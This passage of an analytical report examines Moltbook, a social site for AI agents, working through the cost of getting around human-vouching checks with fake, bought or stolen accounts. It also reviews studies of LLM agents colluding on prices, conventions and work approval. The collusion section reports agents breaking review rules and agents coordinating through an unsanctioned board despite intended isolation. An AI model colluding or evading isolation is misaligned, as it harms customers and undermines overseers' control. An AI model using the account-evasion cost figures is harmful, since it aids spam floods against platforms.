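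The spam flag is also unreliable. Across forty days, it marked 72,342 comments, far fewer than the four accounts wrote in the February flood. The flag therefore missed much of the site's most obvious spam, unless Moltbook had deleted many of the four accounts' comments before Zerhoudi and colleagues collected the data.

### From February to April and later

Posting on Moltbook fell sharply. Gautam and colleagues report 371,085 posts on 9 February, but a median of 20,421 a day in March and April. Cha and Kim's data for 19 April to 3 May contain about 13,500 posts and 33,000 comments a day. Posting was only a little lower in October, at roughly 10,000 posts a day.

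Posting became concentrated in fewer accounts. In the first twelve days, Brach and colleagues counted 34,905 authors, who wrote an average of 6.6 posts each. In the fifteen days Cha and Kim studied, there were a tenth as many authors, and they averaged 58 posts each. One of them posted every few minutes, so in April Moltbook still either allowed an account to post that often or failed to stop it.

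It is unclear whether spam became a smaller share of the site. Gautam and colleagues found that 14.3% of posts repeated a title by the same agent, 64.1% mentioned cryptocurrency and 1.95% used the language of "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which promoters talk up a token and then sell it. These figures cover all 78 days, including the token craze, so they can't show what had changed by April. They also measure different things, and the duplicate count includes weekly reports that reuse a title but misses scams with new titles.

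Even a consistent measure of spam would not show whether identity checks had worked. Moltbook often changed several things at once. For example, it introduced the puzzle and relaxed the rules on following at the same time. Sites also tend to tighten their rules when spam is at its worst, and spam is likely to fall after an unusually bad week whatever they do. It can also fall because a token's value collapses and its promoters have no reason to continue.

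The set of agents also changed. Of the agents with at least five posts or comments in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 92.7% had become inactive before the last two days. Comparing February with April therefore largely means comparing different agents, with different owners and purposes.

The limits on new agents would allow a fairer test, because they end when an account is 24 hours old. Agents aged 23 and 25 hours should be similar in most other ways, and they use the site in the same week, under the same publicity and token prices. If the limits were holding back spam, spam should jump soon after the 24th hour. Gautam and colleagues' archive records when accounts opened and when they posted, so researchers could look for that jump without Moltbook's help.

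## What does it cost to get around a human-vouching rule?

Under Moltbook's vouching rule, an operator who wants another agent needs another X account. In the year to July 2025, the phone verification needed to open a fake one cost about ten cents on average. At that price, an operator could spend about $131 on verifications and repeat the comment flood of February 2026 without breaking Moltbook's daily limit, though setting up the accounts would also take work.

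### Why a site can't simply count people

Sybil accounts are accounts that one party runs but that pass as independent. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that a system can't reliably tell how many separate parties are behind a set of unfamiliar accounts unless it depends on a trusted authority or makes each account use up something scarce.

Without an authority, two accounts can prove that they belong to different parties only by doing something one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. This works well only if everyone has similar resources. If an old laptop can solve the puzzle in time, someone with a hundred times its computing power can support a hundred accounts. The system must also test all accounts at the same time. Otherwise one machine can solve the puzzles one after another for any number of accounts. Douceur concluded that no large system could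 meet these conditions in practice.

Moltbook's lobster puzzle has this weakness because each account solves it whenever it happens to post. A language model that needed two seconds per puzzle could solve 43,200 a day, whether for one account or a thousand.

Storage is harder to reuse than computing power. A system can require each account to hold a large amount of unique data and keep checking that the data are still there, so an operator can't use the same disk space for two accounts. But Douceur points out that this test takes up most of a participant's storage. Moltbook's human claim has a similar advantage over the puzzle because an operator can't reuse an X account, but another X account costs little.

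A trusted authority that knows who people are avoids these problems. Douceur observed that many systems depend implicitly on an authority. For example, one storage network identified computers partly by their internet addresses, so it relied on the organisation that oversees those addresses. A planned change to how computers used addresses threatened the network's security, although nobody had changed the network itself. Moltbook relies on X in the same way, so if X made accounts easier to open, fake agents would become easier to create.

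Later researchers found no easy solution. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers into eleven approaches. About half of the papers either proposed certification by a trusted party or described the problem without solving it.

### The price of a flood

Suppose an operator wants to publish *V* items a day, the site allows *c* items per account, and each account costs *p*. The operator needs *V*/*c* accounts, rounded up, and pays

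cost = (*V*/*c*) × *p*

The four accounts behind the February flood wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all on one day. The table shows what it would cost to post that many comments in a day under different limits, if the site enforced them.

| Limit on each account | Accounts needed | Cost at 10 cents each | Cost at $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | $0.40 | $20 |
| 20 seconds between comments | 31 | $3.10 | $155 |
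| 100 comments a day | 1,314 | $131 | $6,570 |
| 20 comments a day, as on an agent's first day | 6,570 | $657 | $32,850 |

With no limit, one account would be enough in principle, but the table uses the four that the operator actually had.

Vouching and rate limits each add little to the cost of a flood without the other. When Wiz examined Moltbook, the price of an account, *p*, was close to zero, so a cap on comments would have added almost nothing. A vouching rule without a cap would have cost the flood's operator 40 cents. With both, the operator pays *p*/*c* per comment, where *c* is the daily cap for each account. At ten cents per account and 100 comments a day, that is a tenth of a cent. Halving the cap raises the cost per comment as much as doubling the price of an account. An honest owner with one agent pays *p* only once and may never reach the cap.

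The *c* in the formula is the limit the site enforces, which may be much higher than the limit it publishes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found an agent, still active in March, with 58,995 posts and comments and a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them.

### What fake accounts sell for

Many sites send a code by text message to check that a new user has a phone number. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for other people and sell them. Researchers at Cambridge built an index of the prices that covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms (*Mapping the online manipulation economy*, 2025). The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for July 2024 to July 2025. The last column applies these averages to the 1,314 accounts needed under Moltbook's daily cap.

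| What the average covers | Price per verification | 1,314 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, all platforms | $0.08 | $105 |
| United Kingdom, all platforms | $0.10 | $131 |
| X, all countries | $0.10 | $131 |
| United States, all platforms | $0.26 | $342 |
| Telegram, all countries | $0.89 | $1,169 |
| WhatsApp, all countries | $1.02 | $1,340 |
| Australia, all platforms | $3.24 | $4,257 |
| Japan, all platforms | $4.93 | $6,478 |

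The price for X is the most relevant to Moltbook. An operator can choose the cheapest country, since Moltbook doesn't require owners to live in a particular one. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. Those prices would matter only if a site accepted owners from those countries alone.

Accounts on Telegram and WhatsApp cost more, probably because they display their phone numbers. Someone trying to influence an election needs local numbers, and in the month before national elections prices rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. Prices on Facebook and Instagram showed no link to elections, since users there can't easily see where an account came from.

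Moltbook could ask for a phone number, but this might add little to the cost of getting around its rule. The researchers say that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover its cost by selling codes for popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, so codes for smaller sites are extra profit. Vendors could therefore sell codes for a new site using SIM cards that other customers had already paid for.

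The listed prices leave out some costs. Verifications often fail, especially with virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognise. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If attempts to verify X accounts failed as often and vendors charged for every attempt, 1,314 working accounts would cost about $626 from the first vendor and at most $146 from the second.

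Labour could cost more than the verifications. Suppose it takes five minutes to open an X account, register an agent, confirm an email address and publish the claim, and a worker earns $6 an hour. Each account then costs 50 cents in labour, so 1,314 accounts would take almost 110 hours and cost $657. An operator who could automate these steps would save most of this cost, and AI agents that can control a browser make automation easier.

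Bans add to the cost as well, because the operator has to replace the accounts. If *s* is the share of verifications that work, *h* is the labour per account and *d* is the number of days an account lasts, then the average cost per day of a continuing campaign is

daily cost = (*V*/*c*) × (*p*/*s* + *h*)/*d*

With the better vendor and the assumed labour, an account costs about 61 cents. A flood the size of February's would cost about $803 a day if Moltbook banned every account after one day, but only $27 a day if the accounts lasted a month. If Moltbook caught accounts sooner and banned each one after ten comments, the operator would need 13,140 accounts, which would cost about $8,030.

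Moltbook also suspends agents that fail its puzzle ten times, but how often this happens depends on how the site counts failures. In the week after 25 February, 5.6% of posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had failed the puzzle. If failures add up over an account's lifetime, an agent that fails this often would be suspended after about 179 posts or comments. A spammer at the daily cap would reach that number in less than two days, and an honest agent that commented ten times a day would reach it in under three weeks. If the ten failures have to be consecutive, such agents would almost never be suspended.

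These costs would have to exceed what spam earns to deter it. The University of Cambridge page cites a 2022 study that found about ten euros bought 200 fake comments on a typical social media post, or roughly five cents each. In the example with one-day accounts, each comment costs the operator about 0.6 cents, so the operator could easily profit at that price. At 100 comments a day, a one-day account would have to cost $5 to bring the operator's cost to five cents per comment. But the customers in the study were paying for comments that people would see, and a comment on Moltbook, where most readers are agents, may be worth much less.

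### Why free names are hard on newcomers

A site can also make new accounts less attractive by treating them badly at first. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) explain why communities tend to do this when names are free. In their model, members meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Each gains 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. A member who cheats a cooperator gains 2, while the victim loses 1. In every round, a share *α* of the members leaves, and newcomers replace them.

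If members can't change their names, they can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round. A cheater then gains an extra point in one round but loses the others' cooperation in the next. If new names are free, a cheater can take the 2 points, choose a new name and return as a stranger.

A community can discourage cheating by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means cooperating with established members who are allowed to cheat them some of the time. This makes an established name worth more than a new one, so its owner has a reason to behave well and keep it. If a tenth of the members leave each round, the dues have to apply in about 58% of rounds. This approach is more robust than threatening to stop all cooperation as soon as anyone cheats. Under that threat, a single malicious member could ruin the community for everybody, and so could an accident, such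 as a lost connection that looks like quitting a game to avoid losing.

Honest newcomers pay for this arrangement. With few mistakes and a large membership, the average gain per round is about

1 − *α*/(2 − *α*)

compared with 1 under full cooperation. If a tenth of the members leave each round, the loss is about 5%. If a fifth leave, it is 11%. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does significantly better. Some distrust of newcomers is therefore part of the price of free names, and the price rises with turnover, which was very high in Moltbook's first weeks.

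Online communities already have such dues. People who trade Magic: The Gathering cards by post expect the person without a reputation to send first. On eBay, a seller may wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer immediately.

Moltbook's limits on an agent's first day are a mild form of dues, and an operator can avoid them by registering 1,314 agents and waiting a day before starting the flood. Dues have to outweigh what an account can gain by misbehaving before anyone stops it. An account that can publish 46,000 comments in a day may gain a lot, so its dues would have to be high. A daily cap reduces the possible gain, so a site that has one can set lower dues for newcomers.

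An entry fee would be simpler, but Friedman and Resnick point out that people differ in how much they mind paying. In their example, a dollar matters a hundred times more to a poor member than to a wealthy one. A fee high enough to stop the wealthy member from discarding names would keep the poor one out.

They also mention a bond, which a member would lose only after misbehaving. They prefer fees because a bond requires a central authority to judge misconduct, and many people online distrust such authorities. This objection is weaker on Moltbook, because the company already decides which accounts to suspend. Someone with 1,314 fake agents would have to put up $13,140 in $10 bonds, while an honest owner would eventually get the $10 back. The bond would still exclude people who can't spare $10, and owners would have to trust Moltbook not to take it unfairly.

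### Vouching by existing members

A site can instead ask its members to vouch for new ones. Douceur showed how this can fail. If three members are enough to admit a newcomer, an operator who gets three accounts in can use them to admit as many others as they like. If those first three accounts cost ten cents each, the operator could add unlimited accounts for a total of 30 cents.

Limiting invitations helps less than one might expect. If each member can invite two people, an operator who starts with one account can have 2,047 after ten rounds of invitations, more than enough for the February flood. A waiting period helps more. If new members had to wait 30 days before inviting anyone, ten rounds would take about nine months.

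Some sites also publish who invited whom. Lobsters, a discussion site for programmers, publishes a tree linking each member to the person who invited them. On such a site, all 2,047 fake accounts would be on one branch, so a moderator who caught a few could trace the rest and remove the whole branch at once. To avoid this, the operator would need invitations from many unconnected members, some of whom would refuse or ask questions.

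Haifeng Yu and colleagues applied the same idea to networks in which people have several links rather than one inviter. Their systems, SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008), assume that an operator can create any number of fake accounts and link them to one another freely, but must gain an honest member's trust to link to that member. The fakes may therefore form a huge group with only a few links to honest members.

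SybilGuard tests a newcomer by following paths through the network from the newcomer and from an existing member. Each member passes paths on according to a fixed random pattern, so two paths that cross the same link in the same direction stay together afterwards. Paths from two honest members usually meet. Paths from fakes can reach honest members only through the few links between the two groups. They merge at those links, so SybilGuard can limit how many fakes it accepts for each one.

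The number of fake accounts accepted per link to an honest member grows roughly as √*n* log *n* in SybilGuard, where *n* is the number of honest members, and as log *n* in SybilLimit, which uses many short paths instead of a few long ones. In a simulated network of a million members, SybilGuard accepted nearly 2,000 fakes per link, and SybilLimit about ten. With SybilLimit, an operator who wanted 1,314 accounts would need about 132 links. If bribing or deceiving someone into making each link cost $20, the total would be $2,640, about twenty times the price of the phone verifications.

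These limits hold only if fakes have trouble getting links and honest members are well connected with one another, and both assumptions can fail. Researchers who studied Renren, a Chinese social network, in 2011 found that most fake accounts had no links to other fakes, because ordinary users had accepted them as friends. An honest group that mostly keeps to itself, perhaps because its members speak another language, can also look like a cluster of fakes.

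On Moltbook, the links between agents would be nearly useless for this purpose, because an agent can freely follow or answer a stranger, and few agents answer one another. The site would need links between owners who know each other, which it doesn't collect.

### Vouching for code

Open-source software projects, which publish their code and let outsiders propose changes, began to need this kind of protection when AI made plausible proposals almost effortless to write. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch to deal with the resulting surge in proposals. According to Willison (2026), people can't contribute to a project that uses Vouch unless someone has vouched for them. Existing contributors vouch for someone by commenting on GitHub, the site that hosts much open-source code, or by typing a command. They can also "denounce" someone, which blocks that person.

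Friedman and Resnick's model suggests that vouching will do more to limit spam than denouncing spammers will. A denounced spammer can open another GitHub account, but nobody has vouched for the new one. A good reputation is therefore worth protecting even when new accounts are free.

Projects can also combine their lists. According to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, this lets one project check whether another already trusts a contributor. Good contributors then don't have to prove themselves repeatedly, but the least careful project can admit a spammer to all the others.

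Douceur found a related problem when members check newcomers separately. If three vouchers are enough and a thousand honest members check newcomers at different times, one attacker can show a different identity to each group of three and get 333 identities accepted. Projects that share lists could likewise accept one person under a different name in each project. Requiring vouchers from several projects would help only if those projects knew whether they had vouched for the same person.

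Vouch has an advantage over Moltbook's claim process because a maintainer can read someone's code or talk to them before vouching. That takes time, but less than reviewing a stream of worthless proposals. The maintainer also has some reason to be careful, since their own project will receive whatever the newcomer sends next. An owner who claims an agent on Moltbook isn't judging a stranger, and most of the spam reaches other users instead.

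### What a voucher stands to lose

If a member's standing on a site is worth *L* to them, and they think vouching for a spammer carries a probability *q* of losing it, they would want at least *q* × *L* to vouch. At a 10% chance of loss, someone who values their account at $200 would want at least $20, while someone with a throwaway account worth ten cents would accept one cent.

The penalty therefore depends on both the rule and who vouches. If Moltbook suspended a spamming agent and barred the X account that vouched for it from claiming another, an operator with fake accounts would lose about ten cents each time. A real person who used their main X account would lose more, but only the chance to run another agent on Moltbook, since their X account would keep working.

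Vouch lets each project decide who may vouch and how. A project could bar a member who had admitted several spammers from vouching, and a site with an invitation tree could bar such a member from inviting anyone. Harsher penalties would raise the price of a bribe, but they would also discourage honest members from vouching for strangers, especially if members could lose their standing over one bad guess.

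### Bought accounts, paid sponsors and stolen keys

Operators can buy accounts that are already established or verified. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*, a security company's bulletin, lists a seller offering established Google advertising accounts for between £5 and €300, and another selling TikTok accounts described as having passed China's real-name check. These are advertisements, so some accounts may not work as promised. If they do, even an identity check only raises the price of an account, because the person who passed it can sell the account afterwards.

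Such sales can help a community, but only if the buyer wants to preserve the seller's good name. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which people who are about to leave keep behaving well because they can sell that name. A spammer may instead buy a respected account and exploit its reputation until it is gone.

An operator could also pay real people to claim agents with their own X accounts. At $1 each, the 1,314 agents would cost $1,314, ten times the price of fake verifications. Even perfect proof that every owner is a different human wouldn't prevent this, because the owners would all be different humans. A site can make these people more expensive to hire by barring them from claiming other agents after a ban, but someone who never meant to use the site has little to lose. The site would have to make them risk something outside it, such as money.

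A thief with stolen keys avoids all these costs, because the accounts' owners have already passed the checks. Moltbook had about 17,000 owners when its database was open to the public. If each had one claimed agent and Moltbook had enforced its daily cap, a thief with those agents' keys could still have posted 1.7 million comments a day, almost thirteen times the February flood. A ban or a lost bond would then punish the victim. A site that penalises owners therefore needs a quick way for them to report a theft and replace a key. It also has to treat these reports sceptically, since a spammer could falsely claim that a key was stolen.

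When a site tightens its rules against deception, much of the burden falls on honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick describe an online support group for parents of premature babies, where a girl who said she was 15 had deceived the members for months. The group began checking that people really had premature babies, and the suspicion put some newcomers off. On Moltbook, the simplest way to exclude throwaway X accounts would be to require at least one follower. But at least half of the linked accounts had none, and some of those must belong to real people. The rule would keep those people out until they found a follower, and spammers could get around it by buying one.

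## When do AI agents collude, and does knowing their owners stop it?

If Moltbook's vouching rule worked perfectly, every agent would have a different human owner and nobody could buy or steal an account. One person could no longer pose as a thousand people, but two owners could still agree to have their agents promote each other's products. Agents might also act together even if their owners had never heard of each other.

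A good enough identity rule can solve the problem of Sybil accounts, where one party poses as many, by making it possible to count the real parties. Collusion involves at least two separate parties, so an accurate count doesn't reveal it. For example, an ownership record would expose one person who wrote ten glowing reviews of a restaurant. But if ten restaurant owners agreed to praise one another, the record would show ten real people, just as it would for ten honest customers.

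Moltbook offers little evidence about collusion because its agents have rarely worked together on anything. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, where researchers choose the model, the instructions and the rewards, and can see everything the agents do.

### How agents settle on a name

A convention is an arbitrary habit that a group shares, such as driving on the left. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language-model agents can form one without a leader. A program repeatedly picked two of 24 agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see the results of their last five turns, but their instructions did not mention a larger group.

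Matches were rare at first. By about the fifteenth round, groups running on three of the four models had settled on a single letter, while those running on the oldest model took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached a convention.

In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. They had no clear preference at the start, choosing M 50.8% of the time, but by their third turn they chose it 56.3% of the time, and the group usually ended up with M. Testing these agents one by one would not have revealed which letter the group would favour.

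A shared model can also make agents appear to have formed a convention when they haven't. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) repeated the game with more models. With five of these models, all of the first twenty pairs chose the same name, always the first in the list, although chance would produce one match in ten. The agents shared a habit of taking the first option and had not yet had time to learn from one another. Ashery and colleagues had avoided this by shuffling the list for each agent.

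Agents sometimes fail to agree even when they have no reason to disagree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to agree on a number by exchanging messages. The groups often failed, usually because the discussion stalled or ran out of time, and larger groups failed more often. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites a similar limit, that agents settle on one of two arbitrary options only in groups below a certain size, which depends on the model. The naming game may be easier because an agent only has to match one partner at a time and gets points for doing so.

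### How few agents can change a convention

Once a group had a convention, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used a different letter. The rest of the group switched if the added agents made up a large enough share, which ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model and the letters. With one model, the group abandoned the less favoured letter even when no such agents were added.

The benchmark study found a similar spread. Two models switched when 20% of the agents were committed, five needed 30% or more, and two never switched. In one run, six committed agents overturned the convention of a 24-agent group after 162 interactions, or thirteen to fourteen turns per agent.

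Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured the share of committed agents needed to switch a group from one convention to another, for each pair of conventions in a set. They used fairly small models that anyone can download. For one pair, 3% of the group could force a change in one direction, but the reverse change took more than 63%. An attacker with too few agents to replace one convention directly can sometimes go through a third, but fewer than a tenth of the routes through one intermediate convention reduced the total number of committed agents needed.

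An identity rule can make this kind of attack harder. If a group has *N* ordinary agents and the committed share must reach *f*, an attacker has to add

*fN*/(1 − *f*)

agents. For a group of 1,000, that is 21 agents at a threshold of 2%, 334 at 25% and 2,031 at 67%. With fake accounts at ten cents each, the middle case costs about $33. If every agent really needed a different owner, the attacker would have to recruit 334 people. But the rule would do nothing about 334 genuine owners who already want the same thing, perhaps because they hold the same cryptocurrency.

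These thresholds may not apply to Moltbook, where agents don't meet in random pairs or earn points for matching. The experiments show that a small group can sometimes redirect a larger one, but not how small the group would have to be on a real site.

### High prices without an agreement

Agents that settle on a shared letter harm nobody, but agents acting as sellers can also settle on a high price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. After each period, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. It also had a record of the last 100 periods and its own notes. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not suggest collusion or reveal that the rival was a computer. The agents could not send each other messages.

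Two sellers in this market would each charge 1.47 if both chose the most profitable price given the other's current price. A single company that owned both firms would charge 1.92. When Fish and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 in February 2026, its agents charged an average of 1.79 over the last fifty periods, 71% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Profits were 27.19 per firm, 43% of the way from the competitive level of 22.29 to the monopoly level of 33.75.

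Concern about price wars may be part of the reason. In earlier runs with GPT-4, some agents wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid one. To test whether this affected their prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence. Prices rose by an average of 0.039 when the sentence was about avoiding price wars and fell by 0.038 when it was about undercutting the rival. Both effects are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so concern about price wars can explain only some of the increase.

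The agents also faced little retaliation for cutting prices. With the instructions that led to the highest prices, when one agent cut its price by 0.10, the other cut its own by an average of only about 0.01 in the next period. Under the study's demand formula, if both agents charge 1.80 and one cuts its price to 1.70, its profit rises from 32.7 to 35.5 per period. If it keeps the lower price, the estimates imply that its rival will eventually cut its own price by about 0.02, which still leaves the first agent a profit of 34.5. Undercutting would therefore have been profitable, unless large cuts provoke a much stronger response than the average suggests.

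In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how well such high prices hold when the sellers differ. They ran a similar market with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, and set each agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
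| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one running on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion weakened when sellers differed in patience or data, but not when they differed in model size. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one tended to follow. Three sellers raised prices more than two sellers did, but took longer, and with five sellers the effect almost disappeared. A crowded marketplace is probably safe from this kind of collusion, but a niche with two or three sellers may not be.

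### Why lasting names help cartels too

Game theory explains why patience and information matter. Suppose two traders meet repeatedly, and in each round both choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets *R* = 3 if both cooperate and *P* = 1 if both cheat. A trader who cheats a cooperator gets *T* = 5. Each trader cooperates until the other cheats, then cheats in every later round.

Let *δ* be the weight that a trader puts on the next round compared with this one. It is low if the trader is impatient or unlikely to meet the same partner again. Cooperating for ever is worth

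*R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *δ*)

whereas cheating brings *T* once and *P* in every later round, for a total of

*T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*)

Cooperation is at least as good as cheating when

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

At a weight of 0.8, for example, cooperating is worth 15 and cheating 9. At 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and cheating 5.4.

The threat of reprisal works only if the victim recognises the cheater, who can return as a stranger if new names are free. Suppose instead that the victim recognises the cheater with probability *r*, and otherwise cooperates as before. The condition becomes

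*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/((*T* − *R*) + *r*(*R* − *P*))

If recognition is certain, the required weight is still 0.5. It rises to 0.67 if the chance of recognition is one half, and to 0.91 if it is one in ten. Lasting identities therefore allow less patient traders to cooperate.

But "cooperate" can mean sending goods that a buyer has paid for or keeping to a secret agreement on prices. The formula is the same for both because it leaves out customers' losses. In Fish and colleagues' market, a seller who shares the monopoly profit gets 33.75 per period. The best one-period price cut would bring in about 41.0, and competition afterwards 22.29. Keeping the high price is therefore worthwhile if the weight on the next period is at least (41.0 − 33.75)/(41.0 − 22.29), or about 0.39.

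This may help explain why an attempt to make the agents less patient had no effect on prices. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under similar instructions without that sentence. The sentence didn't say how strongly to prefer early profit, and in theory only a strong preference would make price cuts worthwhile. The agents also mentioned price wars more often, perhaps because the sentence drew their attention to the future. Keppo and colleagues specified how far ahead their agents should look, and found a much larger effect.

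A seller also needs to know what its rival has done before it can retaliate. In Keppo and colleagues' market, giving one agent less data on past prices reduced the increase from 22% to 7%. If a site verifies every owner and publishes every agent's full history, honest traders can avoid known cheats, but cartel members can also check that nobody has broken their agreement.

### Collusion that outlasts the partner

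*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether replacing one of the partners ends collusion, using three recent models in a game that Shi and colleagues designed. If collusion depended only on the threat of reprisal, the replacement should end it, because a newcomer has made no threats.

Two agents each did a piece of work and then accepted or rejected the other's. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after seeing the complete record of how its partner had done the work. But the agents could send each other only short messages, and the record never fitted, so the rules always required them to reject. Agents earned 10 points for each correct judgement, however, and because the work was usually good, accepting it usually earned the points. Cahyono counted a round as collusion when both agents accepted.

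Cahyono saved fifteen histories for each model in which a pair had just colluded twice, then continued each history under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the following rounds.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point fine for accepting, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
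| 10-point fine, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| New partner, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| New partner, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories erased, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for a new partner are a little misleading. The pair could not collude because the newcomer always rejected work, but the remaining agent still accepted it in 56% to 99% of its decisions. Telling GPT-6-Luna that its partner was new made no difference. The agent seemed to have learned to accept a summary as sufficient evidence, and it did the same with new partners.

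If the reward continued, newcomers often learned to accept too. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned within five rounds in half of the runs where one experienced agent remained, compared with 13% when both agents were new. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs (77%) where the newcomer used a different company's model. Removing one offender is therefore a weak remedy if the others keep their memories and still have a reason to collude.

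The fines may have failed partly because they were too small. Accepting a partner's good work earned 10 points and drew a 10-point fine, for a total of zero, the same as rejecting it. Accepting lost points only when the work was bad, which was rare. Cahyono's results don't show what a 50-point fine would have done.

It is also debatable whether this was collusion in the ordinary sense. No customer lost money, and the agents broke a rule that made it impossible to approve good work. Cahyono calls their first acceptances a reasonable adaptation and sees the problem in what they did after the reward stopped. When Cahyono made the full record available, so that the agents no longer needed to break the rule, those that had colluded accepted deliberately planted faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

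### What Moltbook's agents lacked

Agents also coordinate outside such small experiments. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used an unsanctioned message board to work together in July 2026, even though their owner was known.

Moltbook also gives agents a place to exchange messages, but it lacks other conditions that the experiments provided.

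| Setting | Shared task | Reward | Memory | Repeated contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming game | Choosing the same letter | Points | Last five turns | Random partners from one small group |
| Pricing | Selling in one market | Profit | 100 periods, plus notes | One rival for 300 periods |
| Checking work | Judging each other's work | Points | Every earlier round | One partner for up to 13 rounds |
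| Moltbook | Usually none | Upvotes | Depends on the owner's set-up | Rare |

Cahyono's results are direct evidence that reward and memory matter. Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, and erasing both agents' memories ended collusion with all three models. Repeated contact with the same partner matters more in a market than for conventions, because a seller can't punish a rival it never meets again, while agents in the naming game didn't know whom they were playing.

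Most agents on Moltbook had few chances to form partnerships. In the site's first days, the median agent had replied to only one other agent, according to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents respond to whatever the feed shows them, not to particular agents they know.

One exception is a small group of accounts that kept returning to the same targets across several forums, identified in *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset for detecting coordinated agents. Comments by one account in the group were followed by more comments on the same post in 99.75% of cases. Busy posts attract more comments whatever the previous one said, though the paper describes comments as triggers that "induce rapid downstream behavior". The heartbeat could also explain some of the repeated visits, since Zenity Labs found that it sent agents back to the same posts every thirty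 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*.

### Acting alike without contact

Agents that share a model can behave as if they had an agreement without ever exchanging a message. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and a group of people open questions, such as naming any city in the world. Some participants earned a reward for matching an unseen partner's answer, and others for giving a different one. Each model's partner was a separate copy of itself.

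When rewarded for giving the same answer, the models matched 72% of the time and people 31%. When rewarded for giving different answers, the models still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Telling a model whether its partner was an identical copy or a person changed its written reasoning but had little effect on the results. Pairs of different models matched less often, though still more often than people.

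Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) also found in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* that models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups. More reasoning didn't help. One model often produced a long explanation and then picked the first option in a randomly ordered list. People did better than the models on some questions where the obvious answer depended on culture.

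Matching choices by two agents are therefore weaker evidence of collusion than matching choices by two people. If colluders always match and independent people match 31% of the time, a match between two people multiplies the odds of collusion by 1/0.31, or about 3.2. A match between two agents multiplies the odds by only about 1.4 if independent agents match 72% of the time. Investigators would need other evidence, such as messages between the agents or a change in one agent's behaviour after it saw what the other did.

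These results also suggest that sharing a model helps sellers keep prices high more than it helps them divide up customers. Two sellers can both charge a high price by making the same choice, but to divide customers they have to make different choices, and copies of one model are worse at that than people are.

An ownership record doesn't show any of this. Two shopkeepers in different countries may use the same model and similar instructions to set prices, and the record will correctly list two unrelated owners. Yee and Koh found no record of which model each agent uses in Moltbook's public data. Adding it would help researchers recognise this kind of similarity, but using different models doesn't guarantee independence, since collusion often returned in Cahyono's mixed pairs.

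*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that competition law deters people from coordinating but doesn't constrain agents in the same way. It overstates the contrast by saying that correlated human behaviour is always intentional, since investors who read the same news may sell the same shares without coordinating. But it identifies a real difficulty for regulators, who may find high prices without any agreement to charge them.

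### What an owner's name is good for

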